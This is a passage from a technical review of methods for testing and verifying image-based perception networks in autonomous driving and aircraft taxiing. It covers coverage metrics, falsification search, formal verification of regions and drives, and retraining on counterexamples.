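Coverage alone did worse than random choice for two of the three models. Coverage multiplied by the model's uncertainty gave the best results on the two new models. The normalisation makes the differences look large, but where a new model clearly improved on the random forest, the combined method beat random choice by 0.1% to 6.3%.

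### Learned feature spaces

Because the digit result depended on a learned feature, researchers have looked for better ways to learn one. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used metric learning, which transforms data so that examples of the same class move closer together and examples of different classes move apart. They took six tables of data, on subjects such as wine, rice and cars, and divided each continuous dimension into five bins. After training a classifier, they split its test examples into those it got right and those it got wrong, and computed the share of training combinations missing from each group. They took a larger difference between the groups as a sign that coverage anticipates errors better. The best of three metric-learning methods increased the difference in 10 of 18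 comparisons, did not change it significantly in 5 and reduced it in 3, all on the rice data.

The sizes of the groups could explain much of this difference. The rice data has 762 test examples per split, so a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 701 right and 61 wrong. A group of 61 examples will nearly always lack more combinations than a group of 701, whatever caused the errors. The paper describes no correction for this. Consistent with this explanation, the difference grew with the classifier's accuracy and was near zero only for a yeast-data classifier with 48% accuracy, whose two groups were about the same size. Cody and Freeman also used all the data, including the test labels, to learn the transformed space, so the experiment does not show that the method can predict errors on new data.

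*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa) measures coverage of feature combinations in a space learned by a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that each dimension captures one feature of the images. As *TEASMA* (2023) notes, this works only for inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training images. Cody and colleagues trained their autoencoder on upright digits and then applied it to rotated ones, so it is unclear what its regions mean for digits rotated by 90 degrees. *TEASMA* estimates the link between coverage and faults separately for each model, which implies that 80% coverage does not indicate the same thing about faults in every model.

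*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) generates test images that cover combinations in the rare parts of a learned space. It targeted rare failures more effectively than existing methods, but because it combines coverage with rarity, the result does not show how much coverage contributed.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue that measures of coverage based on a network's neurons divide the space of inputs so finely that adversarial examples are everywhere in it and natural images are very sparse. In their first experiments with natural images, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network got wrong.

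In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified two adversarial attack algorithms to raise neuron coverage by making the altered images also activate idle neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the success of the attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 of 64 correlations were negative), and it pushed the networks' answers towards particular classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless. Their experiments counted only successful pixel attacks as defects, so they provide little evidence about failures in ordinary scenes.

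Cody and colleagues reply that their digit results "clearly falsify" the finding of no correlation on natural images. But Li and colleagues measured coverage of neurons, whereas Cody and colleagues measured features of the data and compared two datasets with each other. A correlation for one measure cannot refute its absence for the other, though it does show that the criticism doesn't automatically apply to every kind of coverage.

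The argument about sparse natural images is weaker for scene features. Many pairwise cells in a layer of neurons may match no natural image, but an engineer can fill every cell in the road example with a legal scene. The same problem returns if an engineer adds dozens of features with narrow bins. The warning about goals also applies to scene features, because an engineer can raise coverage by adding strange scenes that don't help find the errors the model makes in use.

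Newer measures of neuron coverage have not settled whether it predicts where a model fails. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that a leading criterion from 2023 breaks basic principles, such as that adding a test should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not matter. Kim and colleagues also question the ranking of test sets that the criterion's evaluation took as correct. Direct evidence is scarce. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), lists only five studies of the correlation between coverage and error detection.

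### Features, divisions and baselines

Coverage can be informative only if the features affect the model, and engineers can test this directly. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a method that removes one combination of values from the training set, trains a new model, and compares its performance on test images with and without that combination. The size of the training set and all other settings stay the same. In satellite images of aircraft, the image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall. The season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. A coverage figure that included the viewing angle would therefore count gaps that don't matter. The method requires many training runs, and the road example would need 69, one for each pair.

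Lanus and Freeman also report a case in which coverage correctly predicted where a model would fail. A model trained on images of aircraft in Southern California did worse in Northern California, but a model trained in the north did not do worse in the south. The northern data covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern data covered of the northern pairs. This result comes from only one pair of regions. Freeman also co-authored the digit, active-learning and metric-learning studies, so the favourable results are not fully independent of one another.

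The number of divisions matters as much as the choice of features. With 10,000 regions instead of 25, Cody and colleagues would have had 100,000 combinations of digit and region, and 9,000 training images could have filled at most 9% of them. Most new upright digits might then have counted as uncovered, even though the network classifies 99% of them correctly. With a single region, nearly everything would count as covered.

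Dataset size limits how finely each feature can be divided. If every feature has v values and every k-way combination needs m images, the dataset needs at least m × vᵏ images. With 10,000 images and one image per combination, pairwise coverage allows up to 100 values per feature. If each combination needs 59 images, enough to catch a failure rate of 5%, the limit falls to 13 values for pairwise coverage and 5 for three-way coverage.

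Finally, selecting images by coverage has to work better than selecting the same number at random. In the road example, seven well-chosen scenes cover all 69 pairs. Seven scenes drawn at random from the 72 legal combinations cover about 79% of the pairs on average, but 30 random scenes cover more than 99%. Choosing scenes by coverage therefore helps little in a small feature space unless each image is very expensive. It helps more with road recordings, in which some values are rare. Lanus and Freeman cite an experiment that made this comparison. Adding a few images from the new region to the training set raised accuracy more when the researchers selected them by set difference than when they picked the same number at random.

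*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) ranks missing combinations of concepts by estimating how reliably a model can recover each concept from its internal representation when several occur together. The method makes these estimates from examples of single concepts, and testers start with the combinations that have the worst estimates. The expected accuracy on a random test set of any size is the model's overall accuracy, so the ranking is useful only to the extent that the model is less accurate on the selected combinations.

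## Searching for scenes on which the model fails

Engineers can measure a dataset's coverage without running the model. To find where the model fails, they have to run it on generated scenes and compare the results with a specification. In this process, called falsification, they search for counterexamples without trying to prove that none exist. Some methods choose all the scenes in advance, while others use each result to choose the next scene.

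### Missed cars and collisions

A perception model fails when its output is wrong, for example when it overlooks a car, while the system that uses it fails when it violates its requirement, for example by hitting the car. Dreossi and colleagues show with their braking example that each failure can occur without the other. In one version of the simulated system, radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and the car relies on its camera-image classifier, a neural network, only for obstacles farther away. The requirement is that the car never reaches the stationary vehicle ahead.

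When the car started 40 metres from a vehicle at 25 mph, the network AlexNet failed to detect the vehicle and the car hit it. AlexNet also missed a vehicle 50 metres away when the car was doing 28 mph, but the car stayed about 10 metres clear. When the car started 4.88 metres away at any speed from 4 to 40 mph, it crashed regardless of the network's output, because the system relied on the radar at that distance. Inception-v3's isolated misclassification was of a vehicle at exactly this distance, so it did not affect the outcome.

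Searching for model failures takes little compute, since each test needs one image instead of a whole drive, but it finds harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. A search for system failures finds the dangerous errors, but also some crashes that no amount of training data will prevent.

### Turning a requirement into a number

If nearly every run passes, a yes-or-no verdict gives a search little to go on. Formulas in signal temporal logic therefore also have a numerical value, called robustness. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size indicates by how much. (This has nothing to do with a network's robustness to altered pixels.) The rules are simple:

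| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value over time |
| at some moment φ | the largest value over time |

Take the requirement that a taxiing aircraft always stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline, which Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, use for the Boeing system. If d is the offset from the centreline, the robustness is the smallest value of 1.5 − |d| during the run. Here are two invented runs:

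| Second | Offset, run A | 1.5 − \|d\| | Offset, run B | 1.5 − \|d\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Run A has a robustness of 0.2, so it passed by 20 centimetres. Run B has a robustness of −0.4 and is a counterexample. Falsification thus becomes the problem of minimising robustness over scenes, and it succeeds once the value drops below zero.

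Requirements with several parts work the same way. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, require a braking car never to hit the vehicle ahead and to end up no more than 3.5 metres from it. The robustness is the smaller of the minimum gap and 3.5 minus the final gap. A car that stops 4 metres short scores min(4, −0.5) = −0.5, so braking too early also violates the requirement. Both parts are in metres. If one were a speed, the designer would have to scale them before taking the minimum.

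Robustness does not always indicate that a failure is near. In one of Dreossi and colleagues' tests, the car started at 27 mph, 45 metres from another vehicle. The robustness was 9.09 with the other vehicle at the side of the picture and −23.86 with it in the middle. The size of the negative value means little, because it implies that the simulated car drove on through the obstacle. A classifier either reports a vehicle or does not, so robustness can jump from a clearly safe value to one that indicates a crash. The network's confidence usually changes more gradually, which makes it a better guide in a search for failures.

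### Sampling without feedback

Uniform sampling draws each feature at random from its range. If a fraction p of scenes fail, N samples include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1%, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding a failure. If one scene in 100,000 fails, reaching the same chance requires about 300,000 samples, or 104 days of simulated time at 30 seconds each. The share of failing samples also directly estimates the failure rate under the chosen distribution.

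Uniform sampling remains useful when there are few features and failures are common. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use it before methods that need more computation. Uniform sampling found most of the failing runs in their tests on a braking system, which varied the starting distance and speed as well as the images.

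Low-discrepancy sampling spreads the points more evenly, for example with a Halton sequence. Dreossi and colleagues also use a lattice sequence, whose i-th point out of m has the coordinates

(i/m, fractional part of iα, fractional part of iβ, …),

where α and β are irrational numbers. With α = √2, the second coordinates begin 0.414, 0.828, 0.243. The first coordinate climbs steadily from 0 to 1, so the engineer has to fix the number of points in advance and finish the sequence. Stopping halfway would leave half of the first feature's range untested, which does not happen with Halton points.

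In one study, researchers ran AlexNet and Inception-v3 on 1,000 scenes, with the car's position and the brightness chosen from a lattice, then interpolated between the results to predict each network's answer for other scenes. On 300 random scenes, the prediction was wrong 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but overlook those in the middle of the road, which suggests that its training set had too few cars in that position. An engineer can use these predictions to pick scenes where a model is likely to fail before running computationally intensive simulations. The method is less useful for finding isolated failures, because interpolation can smooth them away.

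### Sampling with feedback

The cross-entropy method works in rounds. It draws a batch of scenes from a distribution, simulates them, keeps those with the lowest robustness and moves the distribution towards them. Suppose the day has four periods, each with a probability of 25%, and the first batch has 20 scenes. The search keeps the five worst runs, of which three took place in the evening, one at midday and one in the afternoon. It then averages the old probabilities with the shares among these five:

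| Period | Old probability | Share of the five worst runs | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Midday | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Afternoon | 25% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Evening | 25% | 60% | 42.5% |

The next batch will have more evening scenes. The method is named after a measure of how badly a distribution predicts a set of samples. The shares in the third column minimise this measure. Using those shares directly would speed up the search, but it would give morning a probability of zero, so the search would never sample a morning scene again.

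A simple version of the search keeps a separate distribution for each feature, so it can miss interactions between features. Suppose the scenes contain only dark or white cars, at night or at midday, and the network fails to detect dark cars at night and white cars at midday. Half of the worst runs would be at night and half would have dark cars, so both distributions would stay at 50% and the search would get no better at finding failures.

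Bayesian optimisation chooses one scene at a time and suits simulations that take minutes or hours. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model predicts the robustness μ of any untested scene, with a standard deviation σ. A common rule is to simulate the scene with the lowest μ − κσ next, where a larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty. Suppose scene A has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, and scene B, in a part of the space with few tests, has μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. With κ = 2, the scores are 0.2 and −0.1, so the search simulates B. With κ = 1, they are 0.3 and 0.4, so it simulates A. The search then refits the model with the new result and chooses another scene.

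The usual Gaussian process assumes that similar scenes have similar robustness, which is wrong where a small change in the scene changes the classifier's output. Fitting it also becomes slow, since doubling the number of simulations makes the standard computation take about eight times as long. When scenes have many features, the simulated scenes are too far apart to predict much about the scenes between them.

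### Gradients through the renderer

All these samplers treat the generator as a black box. If the generator is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how each pixel responds to a small change in the scene, a search can calculate which way to move. Let a be the scene description, g(a) the image and c the detector's confidence that it contains a car. By the chain rule,

∂c/∂a = ∂c/∂(image) × ∂(image)/∂a.

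Suppose a detector finds a car in a picture with confidence 0.70, and the derivative of that confidence is 0.4 for brightness and −0.1 for each metre the car moves to the right. A step of size 0.5 against the gradient lowers the brightness by 0.2 and moves the car 5 centimetres to the right. The predicted confidence falls by 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.085, to about 0.62. The search renders the new scene, recalculates the derivatives and repeats until the detector no longer detects the car. Pixel attacks also use derivatives this way, but here every step produces a scene with a known description and label.

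One kind of differentiable scene is made of Gaussian splats, which are coloured, partly transparent 3D blobs that a program can fit to photographs. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe in *Abstract Rendering* how the renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them in order of distance. Sorting the blobs by distance is discontinuous, so the picture can change abruptly when one blob moves in front of another, and the gradient does not predict this change. Features such as the model of a car have no gradient. A gradient search can also stop at a scene that is merely harder than its neighbours, and Li and colleagues point out that this kind of sensitivity analysis gives no rigorous bound on what happens elsewhere. An engineer using gradients to find collisions would also need derivatives of the controller and the car's motion.

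### Many failures or different ones

A search that focuses on scenes with low robustness tends to keep sampling the first bad region it finds. It may report 500 counterexamples that all show an orange car behind traffic cones and miss a smaller region in which glare hides a pedestrian. Uniform and Halton sampling, which don't use feedback, find fewer failures per simulation but spread them over the whole space. Dreossi and colleagues therefore recommend samplers without feedback for collecting diverse counterexamples and samplers with feedback for finding similar ones quickly.

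A cluster of similar failures helps an engineer find the cause, while a varied set is a better indication of how many causes there are. The number of counterexamples alone is not very informative, because a search can inflate it by making tiny changes to one failing scene. To get variety from a guided search, an engineer can restart it from different points, or reject scenes too close to earlier failures if the distance measure reflects differences that matter to the model.

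### The VerifAI toolkit

VerifAI combines these methods. The user supplies a system that runs in a simulator, a feature space or Scenic program, and a requirement. The sampler picks a scene and sends it to the simulator, which returns the trajectory of the run. A monitor then calculates the robustness and, if the sampling method uses feedback, returns it to the sampler. The toolkit records failing runs in an error table. VerifAI exchanges only settings and trajectories with the simulator, so it works with many simulators but cannot use gradients.

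In the traffic-cone example, the car follows its lane using conventional image processing, while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate falls below 15 metres, the car changes lanes. The requirement sets a minimum distance to the cones and forbids overshooting during the lane change. Samplers guided by robustness found the crash with the orange car behind the cones. Dreossi and colleagues call these samplers efficient but report no figures for this example.

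Seshia and colleagues add a failure in which the network estimated a distance of 30 metres as 14.5. That is just below the threshold, so the car would begin its manoeuvre about twice as far away as intended. If the network is wrong, they propose retraining it on the counterexample images. If the run violated an assumption built into the controller, such as one about speed, engineers have to redesign the controller. By 2021 VerifAI could also run several simulations in parallel and search for violations of several requirements with different priorities. A new sampler balanced testing in areas where failures had been found against testing in little-explored parts of the space.

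Dreossi and colleagues also used VerifAI to simulate variations of a real accident that happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. A car turning left hit a self-driving car going straight, and two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other until just before the impact. No improvement to the camera's network could have revealed the hidden car, so the researchers varied the starting positions to see how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the self-driving car for it to avoid the crash reliably.

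### Perfect and always-wrong perception

Dreossi and colleagues developed compositional falsification to avoid testing images that cannot affect the outcome. They first replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right and find the combinations of speed and distance that lead to a crash. They then repeat this with a network that is always wrong, and neither step needs images.

| With perfect perception | With always-wrong perception | Conclusion |
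|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | The car crashes in both cases, so better images would not help |
| No crash | No crash | The network's errors appear harmless |
| No crash | Crash | The outcome depends on the network |

The search for misclassified images can focus on the combinations in the last row. In the braking example, the depth coordinate in the picture is the distance divided by 200, so 40 metres becomes 0.2. The interpolated map for AlexNet predicted errors at a brightness of 0.2 when the other vehicle was near the middle of the road. The researchers generated such pictures and simulated the complete system with the real network. Simulations that started at 25 mph and 40 metres, 27 mph and 45 metres, and 31 mph and 56 metres ended in crashes. Three others did not, including one that started at 25 mph and 45 metres.

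The method depends on correctly identifying the worst way the model can fail. Always missing the vehicle is a plausible worst case for a yes-or-no classifier that triggers the brakes. But a network that estimates distance can be wrong in many ways, and an intermittent error could disrupt the controller more than a constant one. In that case, the search would discard dangerous scenes as harmless. Dreossi and colleagues also map the regions by simulation, so they could miss a narrow band of scenes that lead to crashes.

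Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replace the two extremes with a measure of how much error the system can tolerate. For each true position in a lane, they calculate a set of estimates, centred on the network's typical estimate, that keeps the car safe. A program-analysis tool then checks that the controller is safe with any estimate in the set. In some conditions, more than 90% of the real network's estimates matched these sets, but in others the match was poor. The comparison is statistical, so the proof covers the real system only while its estimates stay inside the sets. An engineer could use the estimates that fall outside to choose scenes for further testing.

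### Proving a whole region correct

No number of passing samples rules out a failure between them. *Generate and Verify*, the method of Serrano and colleagues, checks every point in a region. They connect their lane-marking generator G, which draws a picture from the vehicle's distance d and angle θ, to the perception network P. The combined network takes two numbers instead of 256 pixels. For each small rectangle, or cell, of distances and angles, a solver tries to prove that

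|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

holds everywhere in the cell.

The solver works with intervals. If an input lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the network multiplies it by 3, the result lies between 0.6 and 1.2. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a range for the final estimate, and if every value in that range is accurate enough, the solver has proved that the model is accurate enough throughout the cell. But the ranges can be too wide. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two terms as independent. The solver can divide the cell and try again, but sometimes it reaches no conclusion.

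The solver proved 218 of 400 cells correct, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. This took 208 hours, with up to five cells in progress at once. Counterexamples generally came faster than proofs. They clustered near the marking at negative angles and about 3 metres away at positive angles, so engineers would know which pictures to generate for retraining. A second experiment used gaps of varying width in the marking, a different network and a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres. The solver proved 89 of 242 cells correct, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided.

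Like a proof about a simulator, each certificate covers infinitely many combinations of distance and angle, but only for images that G produces. A counterexample may also result from a defect in G, so rendering the same scene in the original simulator is a useful check. Extending a proof to real images would require a bound δ on how much any real image differs from the corresponding generated one, and a bound L on how fast the network's estimate changes with its input. The error on a real image would then be at most 0.25 + Lδ metres. The generator's similarity score does not provide δ because it is an average.

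### Proofs about whole drives

A proof about a whole drive is harder, because each estimate affects the next image and the ranges widen at every step. Akinwande and colleagues tackled a braking benchmark with 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed and drives of up to 238 steps. Their procedure first looks for crashes by sampling. If it finds none in a cell, it calculates all the states the car could reach, subdivides where the ranges are too wide, and finally works backwards from the collision to see which states could lead to it. The table compares it with the best earlier method, from 2025:

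| Images | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backwards settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells. Nearly all the undecided colour cells were ones the procedure had not yet reached. The images are still only 32 by 32 pixels, and the more accurate kind of perception network is much harder to verify. In 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells for a small convolutional network with an average error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger attention-based network with an error of 0.17 metres.

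Perception errors probably didn't cause most of the crashes. The benchmark's car can slow by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By this calculation, the car would crash from about 32% of the starting states even if it braked fully from the first moment, and the procedure found crashes in 35% of the cells. Comparing the results with those for perfect perception, as in compositional falsification, would identify the crashes that better training data could prevent.

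Researchers disagree about how the generator should represent variation. Older generators use random noise with no physical meaning, so the verifier must consider many images the camera would never produce. Geng and colleagues remove the noise, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. This makes the calculated ranges of robustness 1.9 to 69 times narrower, but a proof then covers changes in lighting or weather only if the state describes them. Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation and tie it to physical conditions with stated ranges. This is more useful to a designer of test data because the certificate specifies the conditions it covers.

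Geng and colleagues also combine proof with sampling. They simulate 1,000 runs, fit a Gaussian process to the robustness of those runs, and use it to predict where safe starting states border on unsafe ones. The verifier cannot prove a cell safe or unsafe if it straddles this border, so the program splits such cells to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. It splits the other undecided cells along the variable that most affects the controller's actions. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, this approach reduced the undecided share of the space from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same time limit. A poor prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every result still comes from the verifier.

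Other work does not use a learned imitation of the camera. Li and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds for every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions, in splat scenes with up to 750,000 blobs. In a second paper of the same name, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) carry these bounds through a neural network. Their proofs apply to the renderer itself, though the scene may be an imperfect copy of a real place. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds the images from geometric transformations whose effects a verifier can bound.

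When a camera looks at an object of known shape, geometry can provide a certified bound on the error in the object's estimated position. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) does this for a fully visible object in an uncluttered scene. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) calculates a certified range of positions from an image, including in a scenario with a landing plane. For one target, this took about 2.8 seconds per image after just under two hours of preparation. Such methods suit runway markings better than pedestrians, because engineers can write down the shape of a marking.

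## Retraining a model on its counterexamples

The scenes a model fails on seem the obvious data to train it on next. Researchers who build robot simulators still recommend this. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) advises generating new training data around a model's real weaknesses and keeping failed runs as well as successful ones. Dreossi and colleagues tried training on failures in 2018, using their 14-variable generator of road pictures.

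### The loop, step by step

1. A sampler picks a scene description, either at random or with one of the guided search methods.
2. The generator renders the picture and calculates the true bounding boxes.
3. The detector predicts its own boxes.
4. A program compares the two sets of boxes. If precision or recall on this picture is below 0.75, the picture is a counterexample. The program adds it to a set of new training images and records its description in an error table.
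5. When the set is large enough, the engineers add it to the training data, train a new detector and start again.

The pictures contain at most three cars, so missing one lowers recall to 2/3 or less, which is below the threshold, and the detector fails. It can pass with a false alarm only if it finds all three cars and draws just one extra box, which gives a precision of exactly 0.75.

The counterexample retraining loop adds only new scenes that the current model gets wrong. Standard data augmentation instead adds cropped, flipped or blurred copies of existing images, regardless of what the model has learned.

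### The link to program synthesis

Dreossi and colleagues describe their loop as an instance of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for writing programs automatically. A programmer supplies a specification and a program with gaps. A learner fills the gaps so that the program is correct on a few examples, and a verifier looks for an input on which it is wrong.

Suppose the partial program returns c × x, and the specification requires x + x. If the only example so far is x = 0, every value of c fits, and the learner might choose c = 5. The verifier then returns x = 1, for which the program gives 5 instead of 2. Only c = 2 fits both examples, and the verifier can prove that 2 × x is correct for every x.

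In this example, each new candidate agrees with all the earlier counterexamples, so no old mistake can return. If there are finitely many candidates, the loop must end, because each counterexample rules out at least one of them. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that this guarantee does not hold when there are infinitely many candidates. They also distinguish two questions a learner can ask a verifier. If the learner asks whether the candidate is correct, a "yes" is a proof. If it asks whether the verifier has a counterexample, a "no" may only mean that the verifier did not find one. CEGIS allows either question, so it is fair to compare it with the retraining loop, but only the first question can lead to a proof.

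When the "program" is a neural network and the "verifier" is a sampler, the method no longer proves the program correct or steadily eliminates its mistakes. Training reduces the average error but allows some wrong answers, so a new network can fail on an image it has just trained on, or on one that the previous network got right.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) shows that a loop of verification and repair may never end, even if the verifier finds a violation whenever one exists and each repair removes all the counterexamples found so far. In one example, a model's output θ − x must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and θ should be as close to 0 as possible. The right answer is θ = 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, one repair is enough. But a verifier that can return any violation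 might return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each repair raises θ to the latest of these values, and θ never reaches even 1/2. If the verifier always returns the worst violation, the loop provably ends for linear models and single neurons. Boetius, Leue and Sutter could neither prove nor disprove that it ends for whole networks with a bounded range of inputs.

The loop can still produce a proof when the task is suitable. Wei, Jia and colleagues, in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, trained networks to predict where a database stores a record. The exact specification requires the prediction for any key, including keys not in the database, to be within a set number of places of the true position. A verifier checks whole ranges of keys, and the specification supplies the label for each counterexample. For a database of 145,000 keys, the loop finished in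 four hours with a network that provably meets the specification. However, networks of this kind usually have fewer than a dozen inputs, and an engineer can specify the correct position, whereas a camera image has millions of inputs and nobody has an equally exact rule for "car".

### Error tables

An error table has one row per counterexample and one column per feature. This small example is adapted from one by Dreossi and colleagues:

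| Environment | Background number | Car model | Sideways position | Distance | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 12 | Toyota | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Forest | 27 | BMW | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Forest | 11 | Toyota | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The sampler sets explicit features, such as brightness and the background number. Implicit features, such as "forest" or the colour of a car, are descriptions that a person gives to pictures in the library. They make patterns easier to understand, but the sampler can't set them directly. To generate more forest scenes, it first has to look up which backgrounds show a forest.

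Features can be ordered, like brightness, or unordered, like car model. For unordered features, the researchers count which combinations of values occur together most often. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so they suggest limiting how many features a combination can include.

For ordered features, principal component analysis treats each failure as a point, with one coordinate per feature, and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. This direction, the first principal component, has one number per feature, and the squares of these numbers add up to 1. For a table of 500 failures, the largest numbers were 0.74 for the first car's sideways position, 0.45 for brightness and 0.44 for contrast.

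### Two readings of the same numbers

Dreossi and colleagues explain that a small number means the model is sensitive to a feature. A large number means the feature is a "don't care" feature, so the model fails whatever its value. But they then conclude from the three large numbers that the model is sensitive to position, brightness and contrast, and they recommend varying those features most.

For a second table, the numbers were 0.77 for sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. This time, the researchers conclude that the model is more sensitive to image settings than to the arrangement of the cars. That does not follow, whether large or small numbers indicate sensitivity. If large numbers do, sideways position comes first. If small numbers do, car positions are still among the most sensitive features, because the squares of the four numbers add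 up to 0.97, so none of the other six features can have a number above about 0.16, and five of those six are car positions.

The first reading is the more defensible one. If the tests covered every level of brightness and all the failures were in dark pictures, the failures would have little spread in brightness, and its number would be small. But a small number can also have other causes. Suppose that positions range from 0 to 1 and brightness from 0.8 to 1.2, and compare two detectors:

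| Detector | Effect of brightness | Direction of greatest spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on a random 10% of pictures | None | Position |
| Fails whenever brightness is below 0.84 | Decides every failure | Position |

In both cases, the number is close to 1 for position and close to 0 for brightness. For the first detector, this only reflects the wider range of positions. A third detector might fail on both very dark and very bright pictures, so its failures would vary more in brightness than the pictures as a whole. The component alone can't distinguish these cases because it describes only the failures. An analyst also needs the successes to know how the tested scenes were spread.

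### Comparing failures with successes

Counts of unordered features have the same problem. Of the 500 failures, 13 combined a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the model "does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads".

Whether this is right depends on how common such pictures were. Suppose the detector failed on 1% of 50,000 pictures. If 1,300 of them showed this combination, the 13 failures would be a rate of 1%, the same as for all pictures. If only 50 showed it, the rate would be 26%, and the researchers would have found a real weakness.

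Liblit, Naik and colleagues, in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, solved this problem for ordinary software by scoring each condition by how much it raises the failure rate. When every feature of every scene is known, their score becomes

increase = (failures with the feature / all scenes with the feature) − (all failures / all scenes).

The white-car combination scores 0 in the first case and 25 percentage points in the second. Liblit and colleagues keep a condition only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lies above zero. This check matters for error tables too, because some combination will be the most frequent even if the failures are random.

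Groce and Visser (2002), in *What Went Wrong*, made a similar point about explaining counterexamples from model checking. Steps shared by all failing runs may include start-up code unrelated to the error, so they looked for steps that occur in every failing run and in no comparable successful one. Likewise, every row of the error table describes a picture of a road, but roads are not necessarily the cause. If engineers know the sampler's distribution, they can calculate how often a combination should appear instead of counting the successes.

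Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, used successes and failures together. They tested squeezeDet, a small detector for driving, on four scenarios written in Scenic and rendered in Grand Theft Auto V. For each scenario, they generated 950 pictures, labelled each one correct or incorrect, and used standard algorithms to extract rules that separate the two groups. They then added the best rule for failures to the Scenic program and generated 500 new pictures to check it:

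| Scenario | Failure rate before | Failure rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car intruding across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, with sun glare | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Nearest car cutting in | 10.4% | 57.3% |

In the first scenario, the rule required a particular car model less than about 9 metres away. The researchers had not expected the detector to do worse on near cars than on distant ones. The second column makes the results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers tried four ways of extracting rules and reported the best result on the new pictures. In the last scenario, one of the other methods gave a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the original. Even so, pictures generated afterwards are a much better test of an explanation than a count within an error table. *Tutorial / Case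 Studies* for the current version of VerifAI describes a falsifier that stores passing samples in a "safe table" next to the error table, which makes such comparisons possible.

### The 2018 experiment

Dreossi and colleagues also used squeezeDet. They trained it on 1,500 random pictures from their generator and tested it on 750 others. Averaged over the pictures, precision was 0.985 and recall 0.984.

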